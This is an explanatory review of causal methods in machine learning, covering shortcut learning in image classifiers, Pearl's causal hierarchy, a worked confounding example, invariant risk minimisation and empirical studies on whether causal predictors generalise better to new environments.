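# Causal methods for robust and explainable machine learning, and why they remain at an early stage

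## What does causality add to a model that already predicts well?

Causal methods in machine learning describe the system of causes and effects that produced the data, and use that description to predict, choose actions or explain results. Most machine learning does not use such a description. It usually relies on empirical risk minimisation, which adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the pooled training examples. The model can therefore use any pattern that lowers the error, whatever causes that pattern. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) cites work that attributes several well-known problems to this disregard for causes, including accuracy that drops when the data change and explanations too abstract to use. Researchers hope that causal methods will produce models that keep working under new conditions and explanations that state what would change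 a result.

### A classifier that learned the grass

Cow recognition is a common illustration of this problem. Farmers keep cattle on pasture, so most photographs of cows contain grass, and a classifier can lower its training error by responding to the grass. Testing on photographs from the same source doesn't reveal this. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five guesses for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

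Beery and colleagues measured the effect in their main experiment using camera traps, which are cameras fixed in the wild that take a picture when an animal passes, so the background at each one hardly changes. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at those ten locations and from nine new ones. Its error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although the species and region were the same. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the new locations was still more than double. The scenery outside the crop therefore cannot fully explain the gap, and lighting, camera type and the ground still visible inside the crop presumably matter too.

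Researchers in the field call each camera location an environment, meaning one source or condition of data collection. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

Eight years later, *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time camera-trap images from Japan, still describes the loss of accuracy at unseen locations as a central challenge. Making models larger does not solve the problem alone. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares models that link images with text and differ only in size. The larger ones gained 2.6% on average on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but lost 4.2% on UrbanCars, a shortcut test scored by accuracy on whichever group of images the model handles worst. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models of the time on 124 misleading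 patterns from real-world tasks, and even the best often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples reduced this reliance, including on patterns that were new to the models, but overall performance fell. That drop makes sense because the grass does help on ordinary photographs, so a model that ignores it loses some accuracy.

An engineer cannot simply list the shortcuts and remove them. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that most detection methods look for subsets of data on which a model does badly at a defined task, and that nobody has an advance list of everything a large model has learned.

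### Seeing and doing

A correlation can predict an outcome well without showing how to change it. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note that the frequency of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, but that adding storks would not raise them. Economic development may drive both. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes two variables correlate without either causing the other. A confounder can also make a real effect appear reversed.

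The hospital sees 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% among severe patients and from 80% to 90% among mild ones.

| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
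| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Someone who reads only the bottom row finds that 58% of treated patients recovered, against 70% of untreated ones. A model trained to predict recovery from treatment would learn exactly that, and as a prediction about this hospital it would be right. As advice it would do harm. Treating everyone would bring recovery to 70%, and treating no one would bring it to 55%. (That 70% turns up in both comparisons is a coincidence of the numbers.)

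A structural causal model makes the difference exact. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, and each equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise, which stands for everything outside the model:

severity = f₁(noise₁)

treatment = f₂(severity, noise₂)

recovery = f₃(severity, treatment, noise₃)

The causal graph shows the same structure as a diagram, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. In the hospital example, arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery and from treatment to recovery. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. To apply do(treatment = 1), one replaces the second equation with treatment = 1 and keeps the other two, which removes the arrow from severity to treatment. Getting the drug is normally evidence that a patient was badly ill, but it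 is no longer evidence of severity when everyone gets it.

The records come from a hospital that treats by severity, and the question concerns one that treats everybody. The adjustment formula gets from one to the other:

P(recovery | do(treatment = t)) = Σₛ P(severity = s) × P(recovery | treatment = t, severity = s)

With the drug this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and without it 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The raw comparison uses the same four recovery rates with different weights:

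P(recovery | treatment = t) = Σₛ P(severity = s | treatment = t) × P(recovery | treatment = t, severity = s)

Severe cases make up 80% of the treated, so the sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. They make up 20% of the untreated, so the sum for that group is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. The correction only changes these weights. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) traces this method, called direct standardization, to epidemiology in 1844.

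The formula holds only if every severity group contains both treated and untreated patients, and severity accounts for every common cause of treatment and recovery. If richer patients get the drug more often and also recover more often for other reasons, the formula gives a wrong number with no sign of the error. An effect is identifiable if unlimited data on the recorded variables, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Under the two conditions above, the drug's effect is identifiable when the data include severity, but not when severity is missing.

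### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. In an example from *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as a shop doubling a price. Old sales figures are not enough to answer this kind of question, because whatever raised the price in the past may also have affected customers in other ways. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in the same case if something had been different, as when a person asks whether the aspirin stopped their headache.

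Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse, and Wang and colleagues repeat a textbook example that shows the difference. Someone can win $10,000 by correctly calling a coin toss, but calls heads and loses. Calling tails instead of heads doesn't change the chance of winning, so the interventional effect of the call is zero. But the coin landed tails, so a call of tails would have won, and the counterfactual effect is $10,000.

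Data from one level are generally not enough to answer questions on the next. Suppose the hospital's file had no severity column and showed only the recovery rates, 58% with the drug and 70% without it. The same records could come from the case above, where the drug raises recovery by 15 percentage points, or from one where doctors assign the drug by coin toss, severity plays no part, and the drug lowers recovery by 12 points.

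Knowing the effects of interventions likewise does not settle counterfactual questions. Suppose a perfect trial confirms that 50% of severe patients recover with the drug and 30% without it, and we want to know the chance that the drug would have helped an untreated severe patient who did not recover. If the drug never prevents a recovery, it helps 20 in every 100 severe patients. Since 70 in every 100 fail to recover without it, the chance is 20/70, or 29%. But the drug might instead prevent recovery in the 30 who would have recovered without it and help 50 of the other 70. The trial results would be the same, but the chance would be 50/70, or 71%. A bigger trial does not narrow this range, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug.

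Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove the general version, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. If one draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that its facts at one level determine all its facts at the next. The proof resembles the hospital example. For a typical model, they construct a second that agrees with it on everything at the lower level but disagrees at the higher one. Particular questions about the higher level can still be answered, as the adjustment formula showed, but this requires information beyond the data. In the hospital example, the causal graph provided that information.

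### What a causal model promises

The mechanism of an outcome is the process that produces it from its direct causes. A predictor built on this mechanism is robust to changes in the rest of the system as long as the mechanism itself stays fixed.

If a second hospital with the same mix of patients assigned the drug by coin toss, 70% of patients would recover with the drug and 55% without it. A predictor that uses treatment alone would put these rates at 58% and 70%, wrongly ranking no treatment above the drug. A predictor that uses both treatment and severity would still be right about all four kinds of patient, even if the share of severe cases changed. Its predictions would fail for a weaker batch of the drug, which would change the recovery mechanism, and it has no basis for predictions about a form of the disease absent from the records.

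Schölkopf and colleagues expect one mechanism to stay the same when another changes because of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. According to this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that neither inform nor influence one another. In their example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland produce different joint data on altitude and temperature because altitudes are distributed differently in the two countries. The expected temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same in both, because physics determines it. A model that factors the data as P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude) therefore has to relearn only P(altitude) when applied to the other country, whereas a model that factors them as P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature) can't safely reuse either factor.

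They draw from the principle a hypothesis called sparse mechanism shift, that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms. The second hospital is an example, since the coin toss replaces one of the three equations. An analyst who had modelled the first hospital's records backwards (recovery, then treatment given recovery, then severity given both) would find all three parts changed at the second hospital. For example, the share of severe cases among patients who took the drug and recovered drops from 69% to 36%.

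This assumes that intervening on treatment leaves the equation for recovery unchanged, which can be false. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change how patients behave or report their symptoms. The equation for recovery then changes along with the one for treatment, and the records no longer predict the effect of intervening.

Pearl goes beyond the conditional promise and argues that robustness requires a causal model of the environment, and that methods based only on association cannot achieve it. This stronger claim is harder to defend. Schölkopf and colleagues themselves credit data augmentation and pre-training with some progress on robustness, though they report no consensus on a solution. A classifier trained on images of cows in enough different places may stop relying on grass to recognize them, even if no one specifies a causal graph. Experiments are needed to determine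 whether invariant training, which searches for relations that hold across environments, does better than training on such varied data.

An explanation that names causes is supposed to identify what would change the result, but "the result" can mean either the model's prediction or the patient's recovery. An explanation tool applied to the predictor that uses treatment alone could correctly show that switching treatment from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted chance of recovery from 70% to 58%. The switch does cause the prediction to fall, but the drug does not lower patients' actual chance of recovery. If a manager withdrew the drug because of this explanation, recovery would fall from the present 64% to 55%.

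### From Pearl to causal representation learning

Most of these tools were developed before machine learning researchers took an interest in them. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew path diagrams, the ancestors of causal graphs, in 1921. In econometrics, Trygve Haavelmo represented interventions by modifying equations in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold made the operation explicit in 1960, calling it "wiping out". James Robins published the general form of the adjustment formula in 1986. Pearl joined the equations to the graphs. In an account that Bareinboim and colleagues quote, he says the key was a slide that the philosopher Peter Spirtes showed at a 1991 lecture in Uppsala, illustrating how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable. In 1995 Pearl published the do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the effect of an intervention from a graph and observational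 data where the assumptions allow it.

By 2018 Pearl was using the hierarchy to criticise deep learning, arguing that a system that optimises some property of the observed data stays at the level of association, however sophisticated the property. Schölkopf and colleagues agreed with much of this, but noted that work on causality had mostly begun with variables that somebody had already defined, such as severity and treatment. A photograph contains only pixel values, not variables for "animal" or "background". They call the recovery of causal variables from raw data "causal representation learning", and researchers now prove theorems about when it is possible at all. The attraction was that, if the recovered variables matched real mechanisms, a system entering a new environment would need to adapt only a few modules, from few examples, and could reuse the rest.

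Their paper also includes a table of what each kind of model can do. It lists "yes" for structural causal models and "no" for statistical models on both prediction under distribution shift and counterfactuals. For learning from data, it lists "yes" for statistical models and a question mark for every kind of causal model.

### Three ways of failing to scale

That uncertainty can come from a lack of computation, data or assumptions, and each has a different remedy. Computation is a limit because the number of possible causal graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Faster hardware and better search algorithms make it possible to search graphs with more variables.

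Data run short even when the graph is known. The hospital example had one confounder with two values, so the adjustment formula needed four recovery rates. With 20 yes-or-no confounders, there are more than a million kinds of patient. The formula needs recovery rates for both treated and untreated patients of each kind, and any real archive would have no records for most of these groups. More records help, as do models that estimate a group's recovery rate using data from similar patients, which large neural networks do well.

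Without the severity column, a billion records would make the estimates of the observed recovery rates, 58% and 70%, very precise but would not identify the interventional rates, 70% and 55%. Pearl writes that observation alone cannot yield an interventional quantity "regardless of how big the data", and Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computing time or memory changes this. The records also cannot establish whether the causal assumptions are true. Pearl works through a graph with the hospital's three arrows and finds that it has no testable implications, because any data on the three variables would fit it. The answer therefore depends entirely on the assumption that nothing else affects both treatment and recovery. A randomised trial avoids this problem because assigning treatment by coin toss removes the arrow from severity to treatment. With roughly 160 patients in each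 arm, it would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 55% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

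## Do models trained to rely on causes hold up better on new data?

Researchers cannot tell from a single hospital's records which patterns will hold elsewhere, and they often cannot run a randomised trial. But if they have records from several hospitals with different patients and practices, a pattern that looks the same in all of them is a better candidate for a causal relation than one that varies. Researchers have built training methods on this idea for about a decade and have compared the resulting models with ordinary ones in environments not used in training. The causal models have mostly not performed better, and researchers disagree about why.

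A small example shows what the methods are meant to achieve. Suppose a feature X₁ causes the outcome Y, and Y causes a second feature X₂, as a disease causes a symptom:

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. A regression on both features gives each a weight of one half, and its average squared error is 0.5. The causal predictor, which uses X₁ alone, has an error of 1 because it omits X₂, which contains information about the noise in Y. If X₂ = −Y + noise in a new environment, the regression's prediction, (X₁ + X₂)/2, misses Y by X₁ + 1.5 × (noise in Y) − 0.5 × (noise in X₂), so its average squared error is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. The causal predictor's error is still 1.

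Dropping X₂ therefore reduces accuracy in the original environment but improves it in a new one if the link between Y and X₂ changes enough. If X₂ = cY + noise in the new environment, the regression's error is 1.5 − 1.5c + 0.5c². This is below 1, the error without X₂, for every c between about 0.38 and 2.62, so a weakening link has to lose more than 60% of its strength before dropping X₂ improves accuracy.

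### Finding the relations that stay the same

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the idea into a statistical test called invariant causal prediction. The method checks, for every subset of the features, whether a single regression on that subset fits all the environments, with the same error distribution in each. It keeps only the features that appear in every passing subset. The set of true causes should pass, so with high probability every feature the method keeps is a true cause.

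For the example above, take a second training environment in which X₁ has variance 4 and X₂ = ½Y + noise. These are the best weights and the resulting errors:

| Features used | Weights, first environment | Weights, second environment | Error, first | Error, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

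Only X₁ passes, although using both features gives a smaller error in each environment. The method is also very conservative. If X₁ had variance 1 in both environments, the empty subset would pass too, with an error of 2 in each. The method would then name no causes, because the empty subset contains no features.

The test has other limits. The number of subsets to test doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features. Even the true causes fail the test if the amount of noise in Y differs between environments. In a photograph, the only features are pixels, and no pixel is a plausible cause of the label "cow".

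### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to extend the idea to neural networks, which learn their own features. They divide a network into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. They look for a representation for which the same classifier is best in every environment. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the best weight for grass differs between the two countries, so a representation that includes grass doesn't meet this condition. A representation based only on the animal's shape should meet it.

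Writing Rᵉ for the risk, which is the average error in environment e, the method solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

Each condition contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this version impractical for a large network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ output the prediction itself and fix the classifier as multiplication by the number 1. If multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or slightly less than 1 would reduce the error in some environment, then 1 is not the best classifier there, and the gradient of the risk with respect to the multiplier is not zero. The practical method adds the square of that gradient to the ordinary training objective:

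minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (gradient of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for invariance. Predicting with X₁ alone gives a gradient of zero in both of the table's training environments. Predicting with (X₁ + X₂)/2 gives a gradient of zero in the first environment and −1.375 in the second, where multiplying every prediction by about 1.27 would reduce the error. The penalty for predicting with (X₁ + X₂)/2 is therefore 1.89 times λ.

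But a zero penalty does not prove that a predictor is causal. The combination 0.92X₁ + 0.19X₂ also has a gradient of zero in both environments, up to rounding, and its errors there are 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 1 in both for X₁ alone. Invariant risk minimisation would therefore select this combination even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If X₂ then reversed its sign, the combination's error would be 1.52, much lower than the ordinary regression's 3.5 but higher than the causal predictor's 1. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes another simple problem on which the method selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse.

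A third environment with a different link would generally rule out the combination. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models, but it requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of features and r is the number of dimensions the representation keeps. In this example, that means more than three. They call the requirement pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

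### How many environments are enough?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a more precise answer for classification. In its model, a label of +1 or −1 generates two groups of features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the environmental features relate to it in a way that varies between environments. The learner sees only a mixture of the two groups but has unlimited data from each training environment, so any failure is due to the method rather than a shortage of examples.

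When the mixture is linear, the outcome depends on whether the number of environments exceeds the number of environmental dimensions. Above that threshold, invariant risk minimisation recovers exactly the best predictor that uses only invariant features. At or below it, the solution relies on environmental features, and some predictors that use nothing else have a lower training error than the invariant one. Each environment rules out some ways of combining the environmental features. With three environments and ten such features, some weighted mixture of the ten still predicts the label equally well in all three, and the training data cannot distinguish it from a causal feature. (The threshold depends on details of their model, such as the invariant features having the same distribution everywhere. In the regression example, two environments were too few for one unstable feature.)

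Photographs have far more backgrounds, lighting conditions and camera effects than any data set has environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this to be typical of complex data. For non-linear mixtures, they construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the invariant one on the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty. But on nearly all data from environments sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary model, and if the environmental correlations are reversed, its accuracy is close to zero. This is possible because the penalty depends only on what the network does with training examples. The same failures affect several successors of the method, including Risk Extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in risk between environments.

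The non-linear theorem proves that a bad solution exists and scores almost as well as the best one, but not that training a real network would produce it, so experiments still matter.

### Colored MNIST and DomainBed

The experiment that made invariant risk minimisation well known used an artificial data set called Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues took images of handwritten digits and labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognised every digit could predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

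| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training rewarded the use of colour because colour was the better predictor in both training environments. Invariant risk minimisation recovered most of the accuracy of a model given no colour information, without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. But the experiment's design suited the method. It had one misleading feature, whose strength differed clearly between the two training environments, and the feature's relationship with the label reversed completely at test time.

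Two of the method's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), then ran a much broader comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They released DomainBed, a test suite for domain generalisation, the task of training on some environments and predicting in a new one. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on the suite's seven image data sets, under identical conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of these methods and improved on the averages that earlier papers had reported.

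Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that results depend heavily on how the experimenter chooses settings such as λ. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% across the seven data sets when they chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, 63.8% when they used one whole training environment set aside for this, and 68.9% when they used data from the test environment. On Colored MNIST alone, the three figures were 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5%. Someone facing a truly new environment has no data from it to tune on, so researchers who tuned on the test environment without saying so could report a large gain that had little to do with their method.

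*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) also attributes the early gains largely to inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. DomainBed has gaps too. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. A network pretrained on a million web photographs may already have been trained on images from the supposedly unseen environment.

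### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

DomainBed tests whether methods cope with unfamiliar images, which is different from testing whether they avoid misleading clues. According to *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of deliberately planted shortcuts, Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed data set designed around a shortcut. In the others, the images change from photographs to sketches or from one camera to another, but no particular clue has to start pointing to the wrong answer. If no clue becomes seriously misleading, a method that ignores such clues gains nothing from doing so and performs worse than one that uses them.

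The choice of environments matters even within Colored MNIST. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments that added a fourth environment to the usual three. When colour was correlated with the label in the same direction in the new environment as in the majority, the tested methods still did far worse on the environment where the correlation was reversed than on the others. When the new environment also had the reversed correlation, this gap nearly disappeared. Adding one environment in which the shortcut fails can therefore provide much of the robustness that a special training objective is meant to provide.

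Researchers have since made the same criticism at the field's main conferences. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. A harmful shortcut should produce the opposite pattern, because relying on it makes a model more accurate in the training environments but less accurate in new ones. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a paper for the ICLR conference in 2026, Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues argue that benchmarks with this pattern lack the shifts they are supposed to test. If they are right, the repeated success of ordinary training on these benchmarks is weak evidence that it is robust to shortcuts.

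Benchmarks can contain harmful shortcuts that their average scores conceal, so those averages don't show that such shortcuts are rare in realistic data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a benchmark's test images for a subset on which models tend to do worse the better they do on data like their training data. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained over half the test set. Finding some exceptions proves little, because the method is designed to search for them. The size of the subsets is stronger evidence, as is the fact that the images in a subset tend to have something recognisable in common.

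This again gives researchers a reason to test causal methods, but it does not show that the methods work. A fair test would need natural data with a known harmful shift, and settings chosen without looking at the test environment. The 2026 multimodal benchmark compares nine methods under the same rules on six data sets. It also tests them with corrupted inputs and missing modalities, such as a video without sound. Those are real problems, but losing the sound is different from having a clue become misleading.

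### Sixteen prediction tasks

Tabular data about people allow a more direct test, because the columns have names and someone can judge which ones are causes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) collected 16 prediction tasks of this kind from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on data from some environments and tested them on data from others.

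The researchers sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. For a diagnosis of diabetes, the causal features included education, sex and having smoked in the past. A wider "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but may also change because of it. The researchers put high blood pressure and heart disease in an anti-causal group, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

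In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both in the training environments and in new ones. This is partly to be expected because the strict causal sets were small. For hospital mortality, only 5 of 7,491 features qualified. But models using the 1,445 arguably causal features for that task were also less accurate than models using every feature. Nastl and Hardt also found that accuracy fell by at least as much for causal models when they moved to new environments, though a causal model should lose less accuracy even if it starts lower. Adding anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments. This suggests that the relationship between these outcomes and their effects stayed mostly the same.

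Eight of the tasks had enough training environments to test specialised methods. After tuning, invariant risk minimisation and REx typically performed within the range of standard models trained on the two causal feature sets. Invariant causal prediction and algorithms that search for a causal graph sometimes failed to run, and when they did run, they chose features no better than the researchers' wider selection.

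According to the theorem behind causal prediction, the causal predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error if the features can change by any amount, every direct cause is in the data, and the mechanism that produces the outcome is the same everywhere. Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory, but they argue that real tabular data sets rarely meet these conditions. In their own simulations, the causal predictor does better only when the shift is strong. They argue that supporters of causal methods should now produce real data sets on which the methods succeed.

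In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied by re-examining the three tasks with the largest gaps. They looked at concept shift, a change between environments in how the outcome depends on a feature. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal were among those that shifted most, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and some disabilities in the task on public health insurance. Many non-causal features barely shifted. A model with access to all the features could therefore rely on stable non-causal ones that were unavailable to a model restricted to "causes".

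A true and fully observed mechanism should not shift like this. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unrecorded confounders, so the study tested whether the assumptions hold rather than whether causal predictors generalise. They add a simulation in which the full model performs better when the non-causal features keep their relation to the outcome, and the causal model performs better when that relation reverses.

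Despite their dispute, both groups say that the assumptions fail in these tables. That supports Nastl and Hardt's practical point for anyone building a predictor. Careful researchers with access to the medical and social science literature chose these features, and an engineer is unlikely to do better. Machlanski and colleagues fault the study for not checking stability before including a feature, but choosing features by that check no longer relies on causal knowledge. It selects whatever has been stable so far, which may well include effects of the outcome.

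### When a confounder is missing from the data

The hospital example shows how a real cause can become an unstable predictor. Without the severity column, a model trained on that hospital's records predicts recovery for 58% of treated patients and 70% of untreated ones. In another hospital with the same drug and prescribing habits, but where 80% of patients are severely ill instead of half, the true figures would be 52% and 55%. The drug works the same way in both hospitals, but its association with recovery differs because the mix of patients is different.

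A feature with no effect on recovery could correct the prediction. Suppose all the severe cases, and no other patients, had a bed on a special ward, and the file records who had one. Adding this column gives the correct recovery rate for each kind of patient at both hospitals, but a method that selects only causes of recovery would leave it out.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), a paper for ICLR 2026, proposes hidden confounding as the general explanation for why ordinary training and models that use every feature succeed. In this account, environments differ because a hidden confounder has a different distribution in each. The confounder affects both the features and the outcome, so several kinds of shift happen together, and methods that assume only one kind fail.

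They analyse the problem using mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let φ be the features that a model extracts, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. The information that the prediction gives about the outcome is

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term, conditional informativeness, is what the features reveal about the outcome within an environment. The first bracket contains feature shift minus variation. Feature shift is how much the features differ between environments, and variation is how much they differ among cases with the same outcome. The second bracket contains label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, minus concept shift. The last term, the residual, is the information about the outcome that the features contain but the prediction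 does not use. Reddy and colleagues link invariant risk minimisation to reducing variation, so the method works on one part of the sum and may lower another.

They then claim that the two brackets cancel when a hidden confounder affects both the features and the outcome, and the features either all cause the outcome or are all caused by it. That would leave only conditional informativeness minus the residual, and the best strategy would be to learn the relations specific to each environment instead of searching for one that holds in all of them.

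The causal graph alone does not justify this step. The two brackets are always equal, so they cancel only if both are zero. Reddy and colleagues derive the cancellation from inequalities that make the first bracket at most zero and the second at least zero, but the first inequality can fail. Suppose the hidden factor is 1 in one environment and 0 in another, equally common one. A feature matches the factor 90% of the time, and the outcome matches the feature 90% of the time when the feature and factor agree and 80% when they don't. The environment then gives 0.53 bits of information about the feature, but only 0.19 bits once the outcome is known. Together the brackets add about 0.34 bits.

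The simulation is more convincing than the general theorem. In the simulated data, the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment, but a hidden confounder makes it appear to fall when the environments are pooled. Ordinary regression, invariant risk minimisation and REx all learn the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics for each environment to the regression, such as the mean and spread of the feature, restores the right direction, and adding a feature that tracks the hidden confounder improves the predictions further. Computing these summaries requires a batch of inputs from the new environment before making predictions there, whereas standard domain generalisation assumes that no such data are available.

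Reddy and colleagues also compared methods on public tables that overlap with Nastl and Hardt's. The figures are average accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 85.22% | 77.00% |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.64% | 73.29% |
| Group DRO (minimises the error of the worst group) | 78.40% | 72.28% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 71.17% | 64.89% |
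| REx | 59.74% | 63.06% |

The first two methods, which use ordinary training, do best in both columns. The size of their lead is somewhat doubtful, because the results are averages over five random choices of settings and invariant methods are sensitive to the strength of their penalty. REx did so badly, even in its training environments, that it seems to have barely learned the tasks. Nastl and Hardt tuned each method over 50 trials and found smaller differences, but still no advantage for the invariant methods.

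XGBoost reached 69.92% in new environments with the strictly causal features, 76.72% with the arguably causal set, and 77.00% with all features. The neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal set (73.84%) than with all features (73.29%). Most of the gain therefore came from adding the arguably causal features, and the remaining, non-causal features added little on average.

Hidden confounders are a less certain explanation for these results. Reddy and colleagues measured all four kinds of shift in their data sets and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But the outcome's own mechanism can also change, for example when states set different rules for who receives food stamps, and that would produce concept shift without any confounder. Their estimates of concept shift also cannot be right as they stand, because seven of the eight lie between 1.88 and 2.13, and a yes-or-no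 outcome carries at most one bit of information. The hospital example shows that hidden confounding is a possible explanation, and the value of extra features is consistent with it, but the measurements do not distinguish it from other explanations.

### Which changes favour which predictor

The equations for X₁, Y and X₂ make it possible to compare the two predictors under different changes. Both were fitted in the original environment, and each row changes one thing:

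| What is different in the new environment | Error using both features | Error using X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| X₁ has variance 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The link from Y to X₂ is half as strong | 0.875 | 1 |
| X₂ no longer depends on Y | 1.5 | 1 |
| The link from Y to X₂ reverses | 3.5 | 1 |
| The effect of X₁ on Y reverses | 1.5 | 5 |

A change in the distribution of the causes, such as an older population or a wider range of incomes, leaves the other equations intact and gives no reason to drop a useful feature. Neither do moderate changes in an effect of the outcome. The causal predictor does better when a non-causal correlation disappears or reverses, as the one between colour and label does in Colored MNIST. It does much worse when the mechanism that produces the outcome changes, because the effect X₂ still follows the new values of Y while the cause X₁ has become misleading.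 A shift in the distribution of an unrecorded confounder can also make the observed causes unreliable, in which case features that track the confounder are more useful than a selection restricted to causes.

Images differ from these tables because the background may add nothing to what the object itself reveals about the label. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) analyse a model in which the label depends only on core factors, such as the animal, and the background, such as grass, is correlated with them. Once a classifier has fully recognised the animal, the grass adds no information about the label. They prove that a predictor which responds only to the core factors, and is as accurate as possible in the training environment, is also optimal in any new environment whose core factors all occurred in the training data.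 A cow on a beach meets that condition if the training photographs included similar cows. When the animal is small, blurred or half hidden, a classifier cannot recover the core factors completely. The grass then becomes useful evidence, and ignoring it lowers accuracy, as dropping X₂ does.

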